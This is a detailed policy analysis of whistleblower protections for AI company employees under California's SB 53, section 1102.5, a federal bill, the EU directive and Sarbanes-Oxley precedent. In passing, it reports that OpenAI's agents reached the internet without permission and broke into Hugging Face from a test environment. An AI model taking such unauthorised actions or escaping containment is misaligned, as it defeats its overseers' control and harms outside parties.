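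In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help because the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They asked companies to drop agreements that bar criticism over risks, to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent organization, and not to punish staff who go public after other routes have failed.

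SB 53, signed 15 months later, grants some of these requests. It protects certain employees who report a danger when no law has been broken, and it forbids contracts that would stop them from telling the authorities. It doesn't protect anyone who goes public.

### Who is a covered employee

SB 53's whistleblower provisions are in California's Labor Code, separate from the duties to publish documents and report incidents. They protect only "covered employees", whose jobs involve dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* finds that this definition could cover only the safety team members who work on catastrophic risks, or could extend to a large share of the company's staff, and the courts may have to decide which.

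The broad reading has some support in the text, because the Labor Code has its own definition of a critical safety incident. Under that definition, the theft of model weights counts even if it causes only a loss of property, whereas a company must report such a theft to Cal OES only if it results in death or injury. Anyone who works on information security is arguably addressing the risk of such a theft, and so might be a covered employee.

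Some companies will have to decide which employees are covered before any court does. A developer must tell covered employees about their rights, either by posting notices in the workplace or by writing to them at least once a year. If it chooses to write, it needs a list of recipients, so an engineer who gets no letter can guess that the company does not consider her covered. A company that posts notices can largely avoid deciding who is covered.

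An employee's rights under these provisions also depend on whether the employer is a frontier developer, and staff at a newer company may not know whether it is. In January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI said that only OpenAI and xAI were publicly known to exceed the computation threshold, although Anthropic had already published a framework to comply with the law.

### What a covered employee may report

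A covered employee may report information if they have "reasonable cause to believe" it shows that the developer has violated SB 53 or that a catastrophic risk from the developer's work creates a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety.

A reasonable belief is enough, so an employee can be wrong and still be protected. The Institute for Law & AI considers this standard friendly to whistleblowers. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, an advocacy group, told the Public Press that whistleblowers would need "a crystal ball" and would have to prove how much damage a risk would cause, but that overstates the burden.

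The belief must still be about a catastrophic risk, which is a demanding test. An evaluator who is certain that a model will kill 40 people in one incident has no danger to report under SB 53, because 40 deaths fall short of the law's threshold. The law sets no minimum probability, so a 1% chance of an attack that kills 10,000 may qualify, but the evaluator would have to persuade a court that the risk is "material" and the danger "substantial". Few people in AI safety can confidently estimate either the probability or the death toll, and the Institute for Law & AI worries that this uncertainty will keep people quiet.

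Several serious dangers fall outside the definition altogether:

- hundreds of deaths that would occur in separate incidents;
- a cyberattack that a person directs the model to carry out;
- harm from lawful activity of the federal government.

Luskin (2025) points out in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* that lawful activity can still harm people's health, as atomic bomb tests in Nevada did. Many everyday safety concerns also fall short of what SB 53 counts as a catastrophic risk. According to Sayidali and colleagues, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI said the dismissal had nothing to do with her objections. Whatever the reason, concerns about children using a chatbot would not normally meet SB 53's threshold.

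SB 53's whistleblower provisions reach further than the rest of the law in one respect, because the reported danger can come from any general-purpose model that a frontier developer builds, including one trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. The company might not have to publish a model report on a small model that is unusually capable in biology, but a covered employee could still warn the state about it.

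SB 53 also limits who may receive the report. Outside the company, the employee can go to the Attorney General or a federal authority. Inside it, she can tell a manager she answers to, or a fellow covered employee who has the power to look into the problem or fix it. Cal OES is not on this list, although companies send their own incident reports there. Luskin and the Institute for Law & AI both find it unclear whether a member of Congress is a "federal authority".

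### Which contracts the law forbids

A frontier developer may not make or enforce a contract or policy that prevents a covered employee from making these reports. It also may not enter into a contract that prevents a covered employee from making a report protected by section 1102.5, California's general whistleblower statute. SB 53 does not otherwise forbid non-disparagement agreements. If a covered employee signed OpenAI's 2024 agreement today, the company could not use it to keep her from warning the Attorney General, but SB 53 would not stop it from enforcing the agreement against public criticism.

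It is less clear whether she would keep her equity. SB 53 does not mention companies taking back equity, an omission the Public Press criticizes, but it also lists no other specific forms of retaliation, according to AGORA's copy of the statute. A court could therefore decide that taking an employee's shares because of a protected report counts as retaliation. An employee in Kokotajlo's position would have a weaker case, because Kokotajlo stood to lose his equity for refusing to promise silence, before he had reported anything to an authority.

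### What section 1102.5 adds

Section 1102.5 protects all employees in California, whatever their job or industry (Justia, *2024 California Code*, 2024). An employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the information shows a violation of a federal, state or local rule. She may report it to any government or law enforcement agency, to a manager, or to a colleague with authority to investigate. The section also protects employees who refuse to take part in something illegal and those whose employer suspects they plan to report.

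If the report is about a violation of law, section 1102.5 also protects the whistleblower's relatives who work for the same employer. The Institute for Law & AI criticizes SB 53 itself for leaving out family members, which matters in the Bay Area, where both members of a couple often work in AI.

The section was of little use to AI safety staff when few laws applied to AI safety. SB 53 created duties that a company can violate, so an employee in any department can now tell the Attorney General that the company skipped a test its safety framework requires, misled the public about a catastrophic risk or failed to report a critical safety incident. SB 53 states that employees who are not "covered employees" keep this right.

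How much employees can report depends on what the company has promised. If a framework requires an outside test before each release, any employee who learns that the company skipped one can report a violation. OpenAI's framework says that the company "may" seek input from outside experts, so if it sought none, employees would have no violation to report on that ground, and the Attorney General would have none to pursue.

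Section 1102.5 also does not apply when an employer acts against someone for violating the confidentiality of trade secret information. Test methods and training details could easily qualify as trade secrets, so an engineer who hands over the evidence along with a warning takes a risk. A 2016 federal law helps somewhat by giving people immunity when they disclose a trade secret in confidence to an official solely to report a suspected violation of law. SB 53's own whistleblower provisions contain no trade secret exception, which is an advantage for covered employees.

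### Are the protections an illusion?

In a December 2025 investigation, the Public Press concluded that the wording of SB 53 "creates a misleading impression of broad whistleblower protections". This is largely true of reports about dangers that break no law. Thousands of employees outside safety roles have no protection under SB 53 if they report such a danger, and neither do freelancers, temporary staff, board members or outside partners. Bommasani and colleagues had recommended protecting contractors and third parties as well, but according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, legislators removed contractors from the bill to address opponents' concerns. By contrast, the Public Press found that federal aviation, motor vehicle and railroad laws protect any employee or contractor who reports a safety hazard.

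The law protects covered employees who report a danger before it causes harm, though the Public Press says otherwise. It reports that employees have protection only if a problem has already caused injury or death, or if they predict a catastrophe, and its comparison table lists reports made before any harm as unprotected. The Public Press seems to have misread the list of critical safety incidents. The Labor Code uses that list to determine which employees are covered, and does not limit their reports to those incidents. They may report a danger or a violation, and neither requires anyone to have been hurt. Senator Wiener read the law the same way when the Public Press asked him whether it applied before harm occurred, answering "before or after".

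Section 1102.5 lets every employee report violations of law, although the same table incorrectly indicates that only employees in a narrow safety role can. Strangely, an engineer outside that role is still protected only if she reports that the company lied about a catastrophic risk, and not if she reports a risk that the company has described honestly and decided to accept.

An employee fired by the company might also be able to argue that her dismissal violated public policy. Luskin notes that California courts already allow such lawsuits, but finds it unclear how SB 53 interacts with them.

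The engineer would be better off in New York, where the state's general whistleblower law already protects people who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The Institute for Law & AI notes that this law also covers contractors and that serious danger to a single person is enough. Omitting whistleblower protections from the RAISE Act therefore left workers less exposed in New York than the same omission would have in California.

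### The federal bill

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would apply a standard like New York's to AI workers nationwide. It would protect people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, with no minimum number of deaths. Luskin writes that the bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors, but Sayidali and colleagues describe coverage of contractors as an improvement in a later version. The bill would also bar companies from requiring employees to agree in advance to take disputes to private arbitration.

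Congress had not passed the bill by August 2026. In June, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons had proposed nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress treats as must-pass. In September, a coalition that included Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) sent Senate leaders its minimum demands for a federal AI law, and mentioned whistleblower protections only among other measures that "deserve Congress's attention". The defense bill was apparently still open to changes in November, when members of Congress were trying to add export controls on AI chips, according to the *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* by Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026). If the whistleblower bill does not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

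A different federal law could weaken existing protections. The *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that in October Anthropic circulated a draft bill that would override some state AI laws, including SB 53. If Congress canceled SB 53's duties, employees could no longer report violations of them. Section 1102.5 would still protect reports that a company had broken the new federal law, so the effect would depend on how much that law required. Anthropic has said it will revise the part of the draft that overrides state laws.

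### The EU directive

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 covers many more people than SB 53, but it mainly protects reports of breaches of law. It applies to employees, self-employed contractors, staff of suppliers, shareholders, board members, job applicants and former workers, and to colleagues and relatives who might suffer retaliation. Since August 2026, the AI Act has extended the directive's protection to reports of breaches of the Act.

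The focus on breaches matters less in Europe than in California, because the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and mitigate systemic risks. A developer that knows about a serious danger and does nothing is probably breaking the Act, so an employee who reports the danger is usually reporting a breach as well. In California, a developer that openly accepts a danger may not have broken any law.

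The directive also protects people who go public after reporting to an authority that didn't take appropriate action in time. They can go public without reporting first if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the public is in imminent danger, or if reporting to an authority would probably lead to retaliation or achieve nothing. Contracts can't take these rights away.

These rights would do little for most employees of frontier developers, because they work in the United States. In *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return*, Ganz and Koch suggest that American insiders might take their concerns to the AI Office, which has opened a whistleblowing channel. But a European court would struggle to help someone who lost a job in San Francisco, and California law might not help either, because the AI Office isn't on SB 53's list of recipients and section 1102.5 covers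 only violations of American law.

### Five cases

Suppose a large frontier developer finds that its new model gives expert-level help with making a pathogen, and releases it anyway. The *danger* is that the model could contribute to many deaths. Suppose the company also skipped the pre-release outside test that its safety framework promised. That is a *breach* of SB 53 and, for comparison, of the EU AI Act.

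The table shows what each person could report with protection. The first four report to the authorities, and the former employee reports to a journalist. The last column assumes that the person works in the EU.

| Person | SB 53's own provisions | Section 1102.5 | Federal bill, if enacted | EU directive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety evaluator | Danger and breach | Breach | Danger | Breach |
| Engineer on another team | Nothing, unless a court reads "covered employee" broadly | Breach | Danger | Breach |
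| Contractor | Nothing, unless a court treats the contractor as an employee | Probably nothing, with a possible exception for agency workers | Danger, according to Luskin | Breach |
| Outside tester | Nothing | Breach, but with protection only from the tester's own employer | Unclear | Breach |
| Former employee who goes to a journalist | Nothing | Nothing | Probably nothing | Breach, if the conditions for going public are met |

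The evaluator has the strongest position, but SB 53 might not protect even her. It lets covered employees use a company's anonymous internal channel if they believe in good faith that there is a danger, but protects them from retaliation only if they also have reasonable cause for that belief. The Institute for Law & AI points out that she could use the channel properly and still have no claim under SB 53 if the company identified and punished her.

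Sayidali and colleagues conclude that protection would have been uncertain for an employee who had warned a government body about OpenAI's test environment before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. SB 53 would have protected the employee if they had a job the law covers and could foresee a catastrophe, or if OpenAI was breaking a commitment in its framework. An engineer who only thought the test environment was badly built would probably have had no protection under either California law.

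Contractors often do safety work at AI companies, such as attacking models to find weaknesses. The Institute for Law & AI thinks that someone who works full-time for one company on a long contract could argue in court that she is really an employee. A freelancer with several clients would have a much weaker case. Section 1102.5 also applies to "client employers", which may include companies that get workers from a staffing agency.

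Section 1102.5 does not require the violation to be the employer's own, so the testing firm could not lawfully fire the outside tester for telling the state about the developer's breach. But SB 53 does not prevent the developer from dropping the firm or using a non-disclosure agreement to keep it quiet about the danger. Ganz and Koch think outside evaluators are best placed to oversee models because they don't face the same conflicts of interest as insiders. A developer that wanted candid evaluators could write an exception into the contract, but SB 53 does not require one.

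Former employees have the least protection in the United States, although going public may have the most effect. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in a post on X that accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives". The *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the post went viral shortly before Anthropic's chief executive called on the industry to slow down. The post may not have caused that call, since several AI security incidents also came to light that month. Neither California law protects a post like Coxon's, and a non-disparagement agreement like OpenAI's in 2024 would have forbidden it.

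### The case for narrow coverage

Companies worry that employees with a grievance could reveal valuable secrets and call it a safety warning. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, told the Public Press that if too many people had these protections, the number who might use them unfairly "goes really high". He said the final law balances protecting the public with protecting companies' trade secrets.

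However, defining covered employees by their jobs is a poor way to protect secrets. SB 53 allows safety evaluators to report dangers, and they often know more about a model's weaknesses than most of their colleagues do. The list of permitted recipients does more to protect companies, since it limits reports to managers and the authorities. SB 53 also exempts covered employees' reports from California's public records law, and the Attorney General must consider trade secrets before passing the reports on. These limits would work equally well if every employee could report a danger.

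The concern about trivial or uninformed complaints is more persuasive. The Institute for Law & AI lists better-informed reports as a likely advantage of the narrow definition, which covers employees responsible for handling safety incidents. An Attorney General's office with few AI experts might learn more from ten reports by biosecurity evaluators than from a thousand by staff whose only source is an alarming article.

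But SB 53 screens out most weak reports by requiring reasonable cause and a specific and substantial danger. The staff member with the alarming article would fail both tests. Section 1102.5 also gives every employee in California the right to report suspected violations of any law, so the state already accepts the risk of weak reports in every other industry.

The narrow definition may also exclude the employees who first see the danger. At OpenAI, the team that first noticed the agents' message board was not the one responsible for incident response. In a large company, an engineer whose job has nothing to do with safety may be the first to see signs of a problem.

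A low number of reports in the Attorney General's yearly summary could mean that companies are behaving well, that employees are afraid to report, or that few employees think they are covered. The summary only has to count reports from covered employees, so it may show little about whether the narrow definition of that term is keeping useful warnings from the state.

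## Proving retaliation and getting a remedy

A company can fire an employee the day after she makes a protected disclosure. She can then bring a retaliation claim, but to get a remedy she has to file on time and prove the retaliation. Congress has protected whistleblowers at publicly traded companies since 2002, and cases under that law show where these claims tend to fail.

### Filing the claim

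Suppose a safety evaluator tells California's Attorney General that her company skipped a test it had promised in its safety framework, and the company fires her six weeks later. She can sue in a California court under SB 53. She must show that the law covers her job, that her report met the law's conditions, and that the report contributed to her dismissal. The company can then try to prove that it would have fired her anyway. SB 53 sets no filing deadline, and California generally allows three years for claims created by statute.

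The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 works differently. Congress passed it after accounting frauds brought down Enron and WorldCom, and it protects employees who report fraud. They must first complain to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), a part of the US Department of Labor better known for inspecting factories and building sites. Moberly (2007), in *Unfulfilled Expectations*, sets out the procedure:

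1. The employee files a complaint within 180 days of learning about the punishment. The limit was 90 days until Congress doubled it in 2010.
2. OSHA checks whether the complaint describes a protected report, an employer that knew about it, a punishment, and circumstances that suggest a link.
3. The employer has 20 days to respond, and can end the case at this point if its evidence is strong enough.
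4. OSHA investigates and is supposed to decide within 60 days of the complaint. In 2005 it took 127 days on average.
5. The losing side has 30 days to request a new hearing before an administrative law judge, who works for the Labor Department. After that it can appeal to the department's review board.
6. If the department has not finished within 180 days, the employee can take the case to federal court.

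The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, the bill before Congress, would also start claims at the Labor Department. An employee can complain there without paying for a lawsuit. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, OSHA can order the company to take her back before any hearing.

### Two burdens of proof

SB 53 and Sarbanes-Oxley use the same two-part test. The employee must first show that her report was a *contributing factor* in the dismissal, meaning one of the reasons but not necessarily the main one. She must prove this by a "preponderance of the evidence", which means it is more likely than not.

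If she succeeds, the company must show by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have fired her even if she had not made the report. The Supreme Court has described this standard as requiring that a claim be "highly probable". Under SB 53, as reproduced by FindLaw, the company's reasons must also be legitimate and independent of the report. The company has the heavier burden because it knows why it made the decision and holds most of the records.

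SB 53 also copies a drafting error from California's general whistleblower law. SB 53's test is whether an activity "proscribed by this section" contributed to the punishment, but *proscribed* means forbidden, and the legislature must have meant the employee's protected report. The error hasn't stopped courts from applying the test under the general law. In 2022 the California Supreme Court told lower courts to use that test instead of an older one that made employees prove the company's stated reason was a pretext.

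The choice of test can decide a case. Suppose the evaluator had missed two deadlines before she reported. The company had fired one colleague for missing deadlines and kept another who had also missed them. After the report, her manager wrote in an email that he could no longer rely on her discretion. From this evidence, a court finds an 80% chance that the report played some part in her dismissal, a 60% chance that the company would have fired her anyway, and a 30% chance that her manager acted out of hostility. Courts don't really assign percentages, but these show how the tests differ.

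| Test | What the employee must show | What the company must show | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and Sarbanes-Oxley | The report probably played some part (80%, enough) | It is highly probable that it would have fired her anyway (60%, not enough) | She wins |
| The same test with an ordinary burden for the company | The report probably played some part (80%, enough) | It would probably have fired her anyway (60%, enough) | She loses |
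| "But for" test, used for retaliation under federal job discrimination law | She would probably have kept her job without the report (40%, not enough) | Nothing | She loses |
| Proof of hostility | Her manager probably acted out of hostility (30%, not enough) | Nothing | She loses |

Employers can reasonably object that, under the first test, an employee who expects to be fired for poor work could become much harder to dismiss by making a safety report. In the example, the company loses even though it would probably have fired the evaluator anyway. A company can protect itself by recording performance problems when they happen and treating all employees who have them the same way, but a young, fast-growing company may do neither.

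### The January 2026 dismissal at OpenAI

In January 2026 OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, the vice president whose team wrote the rules and safeguards for using its products. She had told colleagues that she opposed a planned "adult mode" that would allow sexual content in ChatGPT, according to Futurism, citing a *Wall Street Journal* report. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male employee on the basis of sex, and that her departure "was not related to any issue she raised". TechSpot reports that the allegation came from a male colleague. Beiermeister called it "absolutely false".

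The dispute does not establish retaliation. Beiermeister objected before OpenAI fired her, but that would also be true if it had fired her solely over the complaint. Sayidali and colleagues, who campaign for stronger whistleblower laws, argue that almost nobody can prove the firing was retaliation, and that everyone still at the company takes this as a warning.

A court would want to know when the colleague complained, what OpenAI's investigation found, who decided to fire Beiermeister, and whether they knew about her objections. It would also ask how OpenAI had treated other executives who faced similar complaints. Most of the answers would be in OpenAI's files. Under a "but for" test, Beiermeister would have to obtain those files and use them to persuade the court. Under SB 53's test, she would only have to show that her objections probably played some part, and OpenAI would then have to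 produce a convincing explanation.

However, a court applying SB 53 would probably never reach these questions, because concerns like hers do not normally involve a catastrophic risk. Many Sarbanes-Oxley claims failed in the same way, before anyone decided why the employee lost her job.

### Why Sarbanes-Oxley claimants rarely won

Early reactions to Sarbanes-Oxley's whistleblower section were enthusiastic. One law professor called it the "gold standard", and the legal director of an advocacy group called it "the promised land". Moberly, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, then examined all of the more than 700 decisions by OSHA and the administrative law judges on complaints from roughly the first three years. Most earlier studies of employment law had relied on published court opinions, which cover only a small and unusual share of disputes.

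OSHA ruled for the employee in 13 of the 361 Sarbanes-Oxley cases it decided, or 3.6%. The judges did so in 6 of 93, or 6.5%. Airline employees who reported safety problems won 9.8% of their cases at OSHA under an earlier law, whose procedures Congress copied into Sarbanes-Oxley.

The table shows how often some of the main reasons appeared in decisions in the employer's favor. A decision could give several reasons, so the columns don't add up to 100%.

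| Reason for ruling against the employee | OSHA | Administrative law judges |
|---|---|---|
| Missed the filing deadline | 18.8% | 33.8% |
| The law did not cover the employer | 15.4% | 28.9% |
| The law did not protect what the employee did | 18.2% | 24.1% |
| The report was not a contributing factor | 35.5% | 21.7% |
| The employer proved it would have done the same anyway | 11.7% | 14.5% |

The judges relied at least partly on a deadline or another legal condition in 95% of their rulings for employers, and OSHA did so in two-thirds of its own. In one case, the judge dismissed a claim as late even though the two sides had agreed to pause for settlement talks and the employer had promised not to object to a late filing.

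The judges were just as strict about what employees had reported. In one case, employees told their supervisors about faulty interest calculations, late refunds and improper accounting, and lost because they couldn't connect the errors to intentional fraud. But another judge protected an employee who had reported a coworker for using company time and materials to make sculptures for retiring colleagues. The judge reasoned that the coworker must have used the mail, so the conduct might have been mail fraud.

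SB 53 leaves room for similar arguments. An evaluator may have good evidence that a model is dangerous but be unable to show that the danger amounts to a catastrophic risk. Her employer could ask a court to dismiss her claim on that ground without having to explain why it fired her. SB 53 does avoid the other common problem, a short deadline for filing a claim.

In some cases, the employee met all the legal conditions and the only question left was why the employer had punished them. Employees won 13 of 121 such cases (11%) at OSHA and 5 of 9 before the judges, though nine cases are too few for a reliable comparison. Moberly thinks OSHA often misapplied the test, partly because its manual explained a different one that was harder on employees. But even when OSHA accepted that the report had contributed to the punishment and required clear and convincing evidence from the employer, the employer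 won 24 of 37 cases.

Employers' lawyers had a simpler explanation, that the complaints were weak (Center for Public Integrity, 2010). Moberly concedes that his data can't show how many deserved to win. Some of the strongest complaints may also have settled. Employees won or settled 14% of the complaints they filed with OSHA, which is much better than 3.6%, although the settlement terms are secret.

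### What happened after 2005

Employees did even worse in the following years. Moberly (2012), in *Sarbanes-Oxley's Whistleblower Provisions*, counted 1,260 OSHA decisions by the end of 2011, and employees had won 1.8% of them. Between fiscal years 2006 and 2008, OSHA ruled for the employer 488 times in a row. If each employee had still had a 3.6% chance of winning, the odds of a streak that long would have been about 1 in 60 million. Either the complaints had become much weaker or OSHA had become much harder to convince.

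Government audits support the second explanation, at least in part. In 2010 the Labor Department's inspector general found that about 80% of whistleblower investigations under three laws, including Sarbanes-Oxley, had left out at least one essential step. In 23% of cases the investigator never formally interviewed the complainant. Between a third and a half of investigators told another auditor they had received no training on Sarbanes-Oxley. The department's review board had also added conditions that were not in the statute, such as requiring employees to connect their reports "definitively and specifically" to one of the law's six categories of violation.

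The most recent figures from OSHA cover 803 Sarbanes-Oxley outcomes between fiscal years 2018 and 2023:

- 9 rulings for the employee;
- 466 dismissals;
- 156 settlements;
- 83 withdrawals;
- 89 cases that left for federal court before OSHA had decided.

Employees won 1.9% of the cases that OSHA decided, about the same as in 2011. They settled 19% of all cases, up from 12% in the first three years. Settlement is now by far the most common way to get something from a complaint. A law can affect settlements even if employees rarely win, because an employer will pay more to settle a case it might lose.

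Investigators' caseloads have since grown. Conn Maciel Carey's *Proposed Changes to DOL's Administration of Whistleblower Protections* reports that OSHA's whistleblower program shrank from 145 full-time staff in 2023 to 114 in 2025. It took on 3,352 new complaints in 2025, or about 29 per person, compared with 22 in 2023. The Labor Department's 2027 budget proposal would move 38 of these staff to a new Office of Civil Rights, which would handle Sarbanes-Oxley and most of the other whistleblower laws. If Congress passed the AI bill and the department carried out this plan, that office would probably handle AI employees' complaints.

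SB 53 claims go to California courts, and the evidence on whistleblower cases there is more encouraging. Moberly cites a study of California trials in 1998 and 1999 in which employees who said they had lost their jobs for whistleblowing won 63% of the time. That figure leaves out everyone whose claim a judge dismissed or who couldn't afford to go to trial, so an employee with a new complaint should expect much worse odds.

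### Two Supreme Court cases about wording

Paul Somers, a vice president at the property company Digital Realty, told senior managers that he suspected violations of securities law. The company fired him. He had missed the deadline for a Sarbanes-Oxley complaint, so he sued under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which allows more time and double back pay. Dodd-Frank defines a whistleblower as someone who gives information to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and Somers had told only his employer. In *Digital Realty v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that Dodd-Frank did not protect him.

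The ruling gave employees a reason to go to the SEC before telling their own managers, even though many companies prefer to fix problems internally first. In 2020 the SEC changed its rules to match, and employees must now have reported to it in writing before the retaliation. SB 53 avoids this problem by protecting covered employees who report to a manager. But it protects only reports to the recipients it lists, so a covered employee who warned only Cal OES about a danger that broke no law could lose for much the same reason as Somers.

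The second case concerned an employer's state of mind. Trevor Murray wrote research for customers of the bank UBS and had to certify that it reflected his own views. He told his supervisor that two leaders of the trading desk were pressing him to slant his research. According to Justia's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2024), the supervisor told him to write what the business wanted and later recommended removing him, despite recently giving him a strong review. UBS fired him. A jury found for Murray, but an appeals court threw out the verdict because the trial court hadn't required him to prove "retaliatory intent".

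In 2024 the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, finding that Sarbanes-Oxley does not require proof of "retaliatory intent," which it read as something like hostility. A manager without a grudge still breaks the law if he fires someone because of a protected report. UBS had warned that innocent employers would be punished for ordinary personnel decisions. The Court answered that an employer is not liable if it can show it would have treated an otherwise identical employee who made no report the same way.

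Holland & Knight's *No Retaliatory Intent Required?* (2024), a law firm's note for employers, sees "nothing new" for them in the ruling. The firm reads the law as still forbidding only intentional discrimination, as other federal employment laws do. This fairly describes the legal principle, but Murray had already lost his verdict because of the requirement that the Court rejected.

Murray, whom UBS had fired in 2012, lost his verdict a second time in February 2025, when the appeals court ordered a new trial. The trial judge had told the jury that a report was a contributing factor if it "tended to affect in any way" the decision to fire him, according to Employment Law Worldview. The Labor Department's review board had used nearly the same words for years, but the appeals court held that a report must actually have contributed to the decision. SB 53 also says "contributing factor" without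 defining it, so the same argument could come up in California.

### What the employee gets if she wins

SB 53 allows a court to order the company to stop retaliating and to pay the employee's legal fees. Those fees can exceed the rest of the award. In Murray's case, the trial court awarded him nearly $1 million, plus about $1.8 million for his lawyers, before the appeals court intervened.

The Institute for Law & AI expects that an employee who wins would also receive damages, although SB 53 does not specify an amount or list reinstatement or back pay. The state's Labor Commissioner can fine a company up to $10,000 for violating whistleblower protections, which the institute calls meagre for companies of this size.

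| Remedy | SB 53 | Sarbanes-Oxley | Federal AI bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting the job back | Possible through a court order | Yes, and OSHA can order it immediately | Yes |
| Lost pay | Not listed, but a court could award damages | Yes, with interest | Double, with interest |
| Legal fees | At the court's discretion | Yes | Yes |
| Ban on forced arbitration | No | Yes, since 2010 | Yes |

Sayidali and colleagues object that companies use forced arbitration clauses to keep disputes private. An arbitrator would still apply SB 53's test, but other employees and the public might never learn what happened. California couldn't easily have banned these clauses in SB 53, because federal arbitration law overrides most state laws of this kind.

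For many AI employees, shares are worth more than salary. Suppose the fired evaluator earned $300,000 a year and was due to receive $2 million in shares over four years. If her case takes three years, she loses $900,000 in salary and $1.5 million in shares. Double back pay on her salary alone would be $1.8 million, while ordinary back pay that included the shares would be $2.4 million. Counting shares as pay could therefore matter more to her than doubling the award. If she soon found another job at the same salary, a court would normally subtract what she earned there, leaving little salary to double.

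Reinstatement would let her start earning shares again, but under Sarbanes-Oxley's regulations an employer can resist it by showing that the employee is a "security risk". An AI company could easily argue this about someone who had access to its model weights. Even if she won, she would return to managers who had fired her.

A temporary court order could help a dismissed employee more than the other remedies. SB 53 lets a covered employee ask for one before trial, and she needs to show only reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law. An order that kept her in her job would protect her salary, shares and place in the field during the case, but she would have to find a lawyer and get to court within weeks of her dismissal.

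Her job prospects at other companies are harder to protect. The industry is small, and managers at different companies often know one another. SB 53 restricts what her employer does to her, but another developer could decide not to interview her, and she would probably never find out why. To compensate her for that, an award would have to cover years of future earnings, which are much harder to prove than lost salary. A settlement might pay her sooner, and an employer that fears bad publicity might offer a good one even if it expected to win in court.

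## Reporting channels and rewards for whistleblowers

Whom an employee tells about a dangerous model affects both who finds out that she reported it and how quickly the warning reaches someone who can act on it. The two main routes under SB 53 are an anonymous channel inside the company and a report to the authorities. The EU's AI Office has run its own reporting channel since November 2025.

### Inside the company

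*California SB 53* (2025) requires every large frontier developer to have "a reasonable internal process" through which covered employees can anonymously report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law's transparency rules. The company must give the employee monthly updates on its investigation and response. At least once a quarter, it must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, but it does not have to share them with an officer or director accused of wrongdoing in a report.

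The Institute for Law & AI considers the quarterly reports the most important feature, because the board learns from them what worries employees and can check how well the channel works. With the monthly updates, an employee who gets an evasive answer knows within weeks that she may need to go to the Attorney General.

The quarterly deadline is slow for AI development. Suppose an OpenAI employee had used the channel on 26 May 2026, when the company's agents first reached the internet without permission. The first monthly update would have been due in late June. But if OpenAI had briefed its directors on 1 April, it would already have met its duty for that quarter. On a literal reading, it could have waited until 30 September, after the agents broke into Hugging Face in July, to brief them again.

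The exception for accused directors is also fairly weak. The company doesn't have to show them the report, but the provision doesn't forbid it from doing so, and the other directors will still see the report. SB 53 doesn't specify who should run the channel. The Institute for Law & AI warns that employees may avoid a channel run by the company's lawyers, whose duty is to the company, or by an executive who might be the subject of a report.

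Outsiders cannot judge a company's whistleblowing policy unless they can read it. OpenAI published its policy in 2024, after the dispute over its exit agreements. Of the seven developers that the Future of Life Institute graded in July 2025, OpenAI was the only one that had published its full policy. SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, does not require companies to publish their policies.

Employees also judge a channel by what happens to their colleagues. In autumn 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, saying they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". The researchers dispute this and say they do not believe they dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been a point of contact for an independent evaluator investigating the Hugging Face incident. Another, Mikita Balesni, says he was told OpenAI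 no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations".

This account comes from *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, by Koch, Alex Turner and Amber Scorah (2026). They campaign for whistleblowers and see the firings as proof that companies can't police themselves. The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. But an employee who heard about the case would have reason to be careful with outside evaluators, who are not on SB 53's list of recipients.

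### Telling the state

A covered employee in California can report to the Attorney General directly or through a whistleblower hotline that the office already runs. Hotline staff refer each call to the appropriate government authority, so someone else will often investigate it.

SB 53 protects an employee's identity less when she reports to the Attorney General than when she reports inside her own company. Luskin points out that the law mentions covered employees' confidentiality only in its rules for the Attorney General's annual report. The Attorney General's office may pass individual reports to the legislature, the Governor, federal authorities and other state agencies, and the risks it must consider first do not include exposing the employee. The older law that set up the hotline requires officials to keep a caller's identity confidential, but only during the initial review.

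The Attorney General's power to act depends on the kind of report. If a company has skipped a test that its safety framework requires, the office can sue. If the company has broken no rule but a covered employee believes its model is dangerous, the Institute for Law & AI finds that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over such risks. SB 53's main advance for whistleblowers was to protect warnings about dangers that break no rule, but the office that receives those warnings may be able to do little except pass them on.

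Ganz and Koch note that officials at the Attorney General's office must also be able to test whether a claim about bioweapons or loss of control is true, and that the office had announced it was hiring an AI expert. Nobody outside the office knows how many covered employees have reported so far, and its first yearly summary is not due until 2027.

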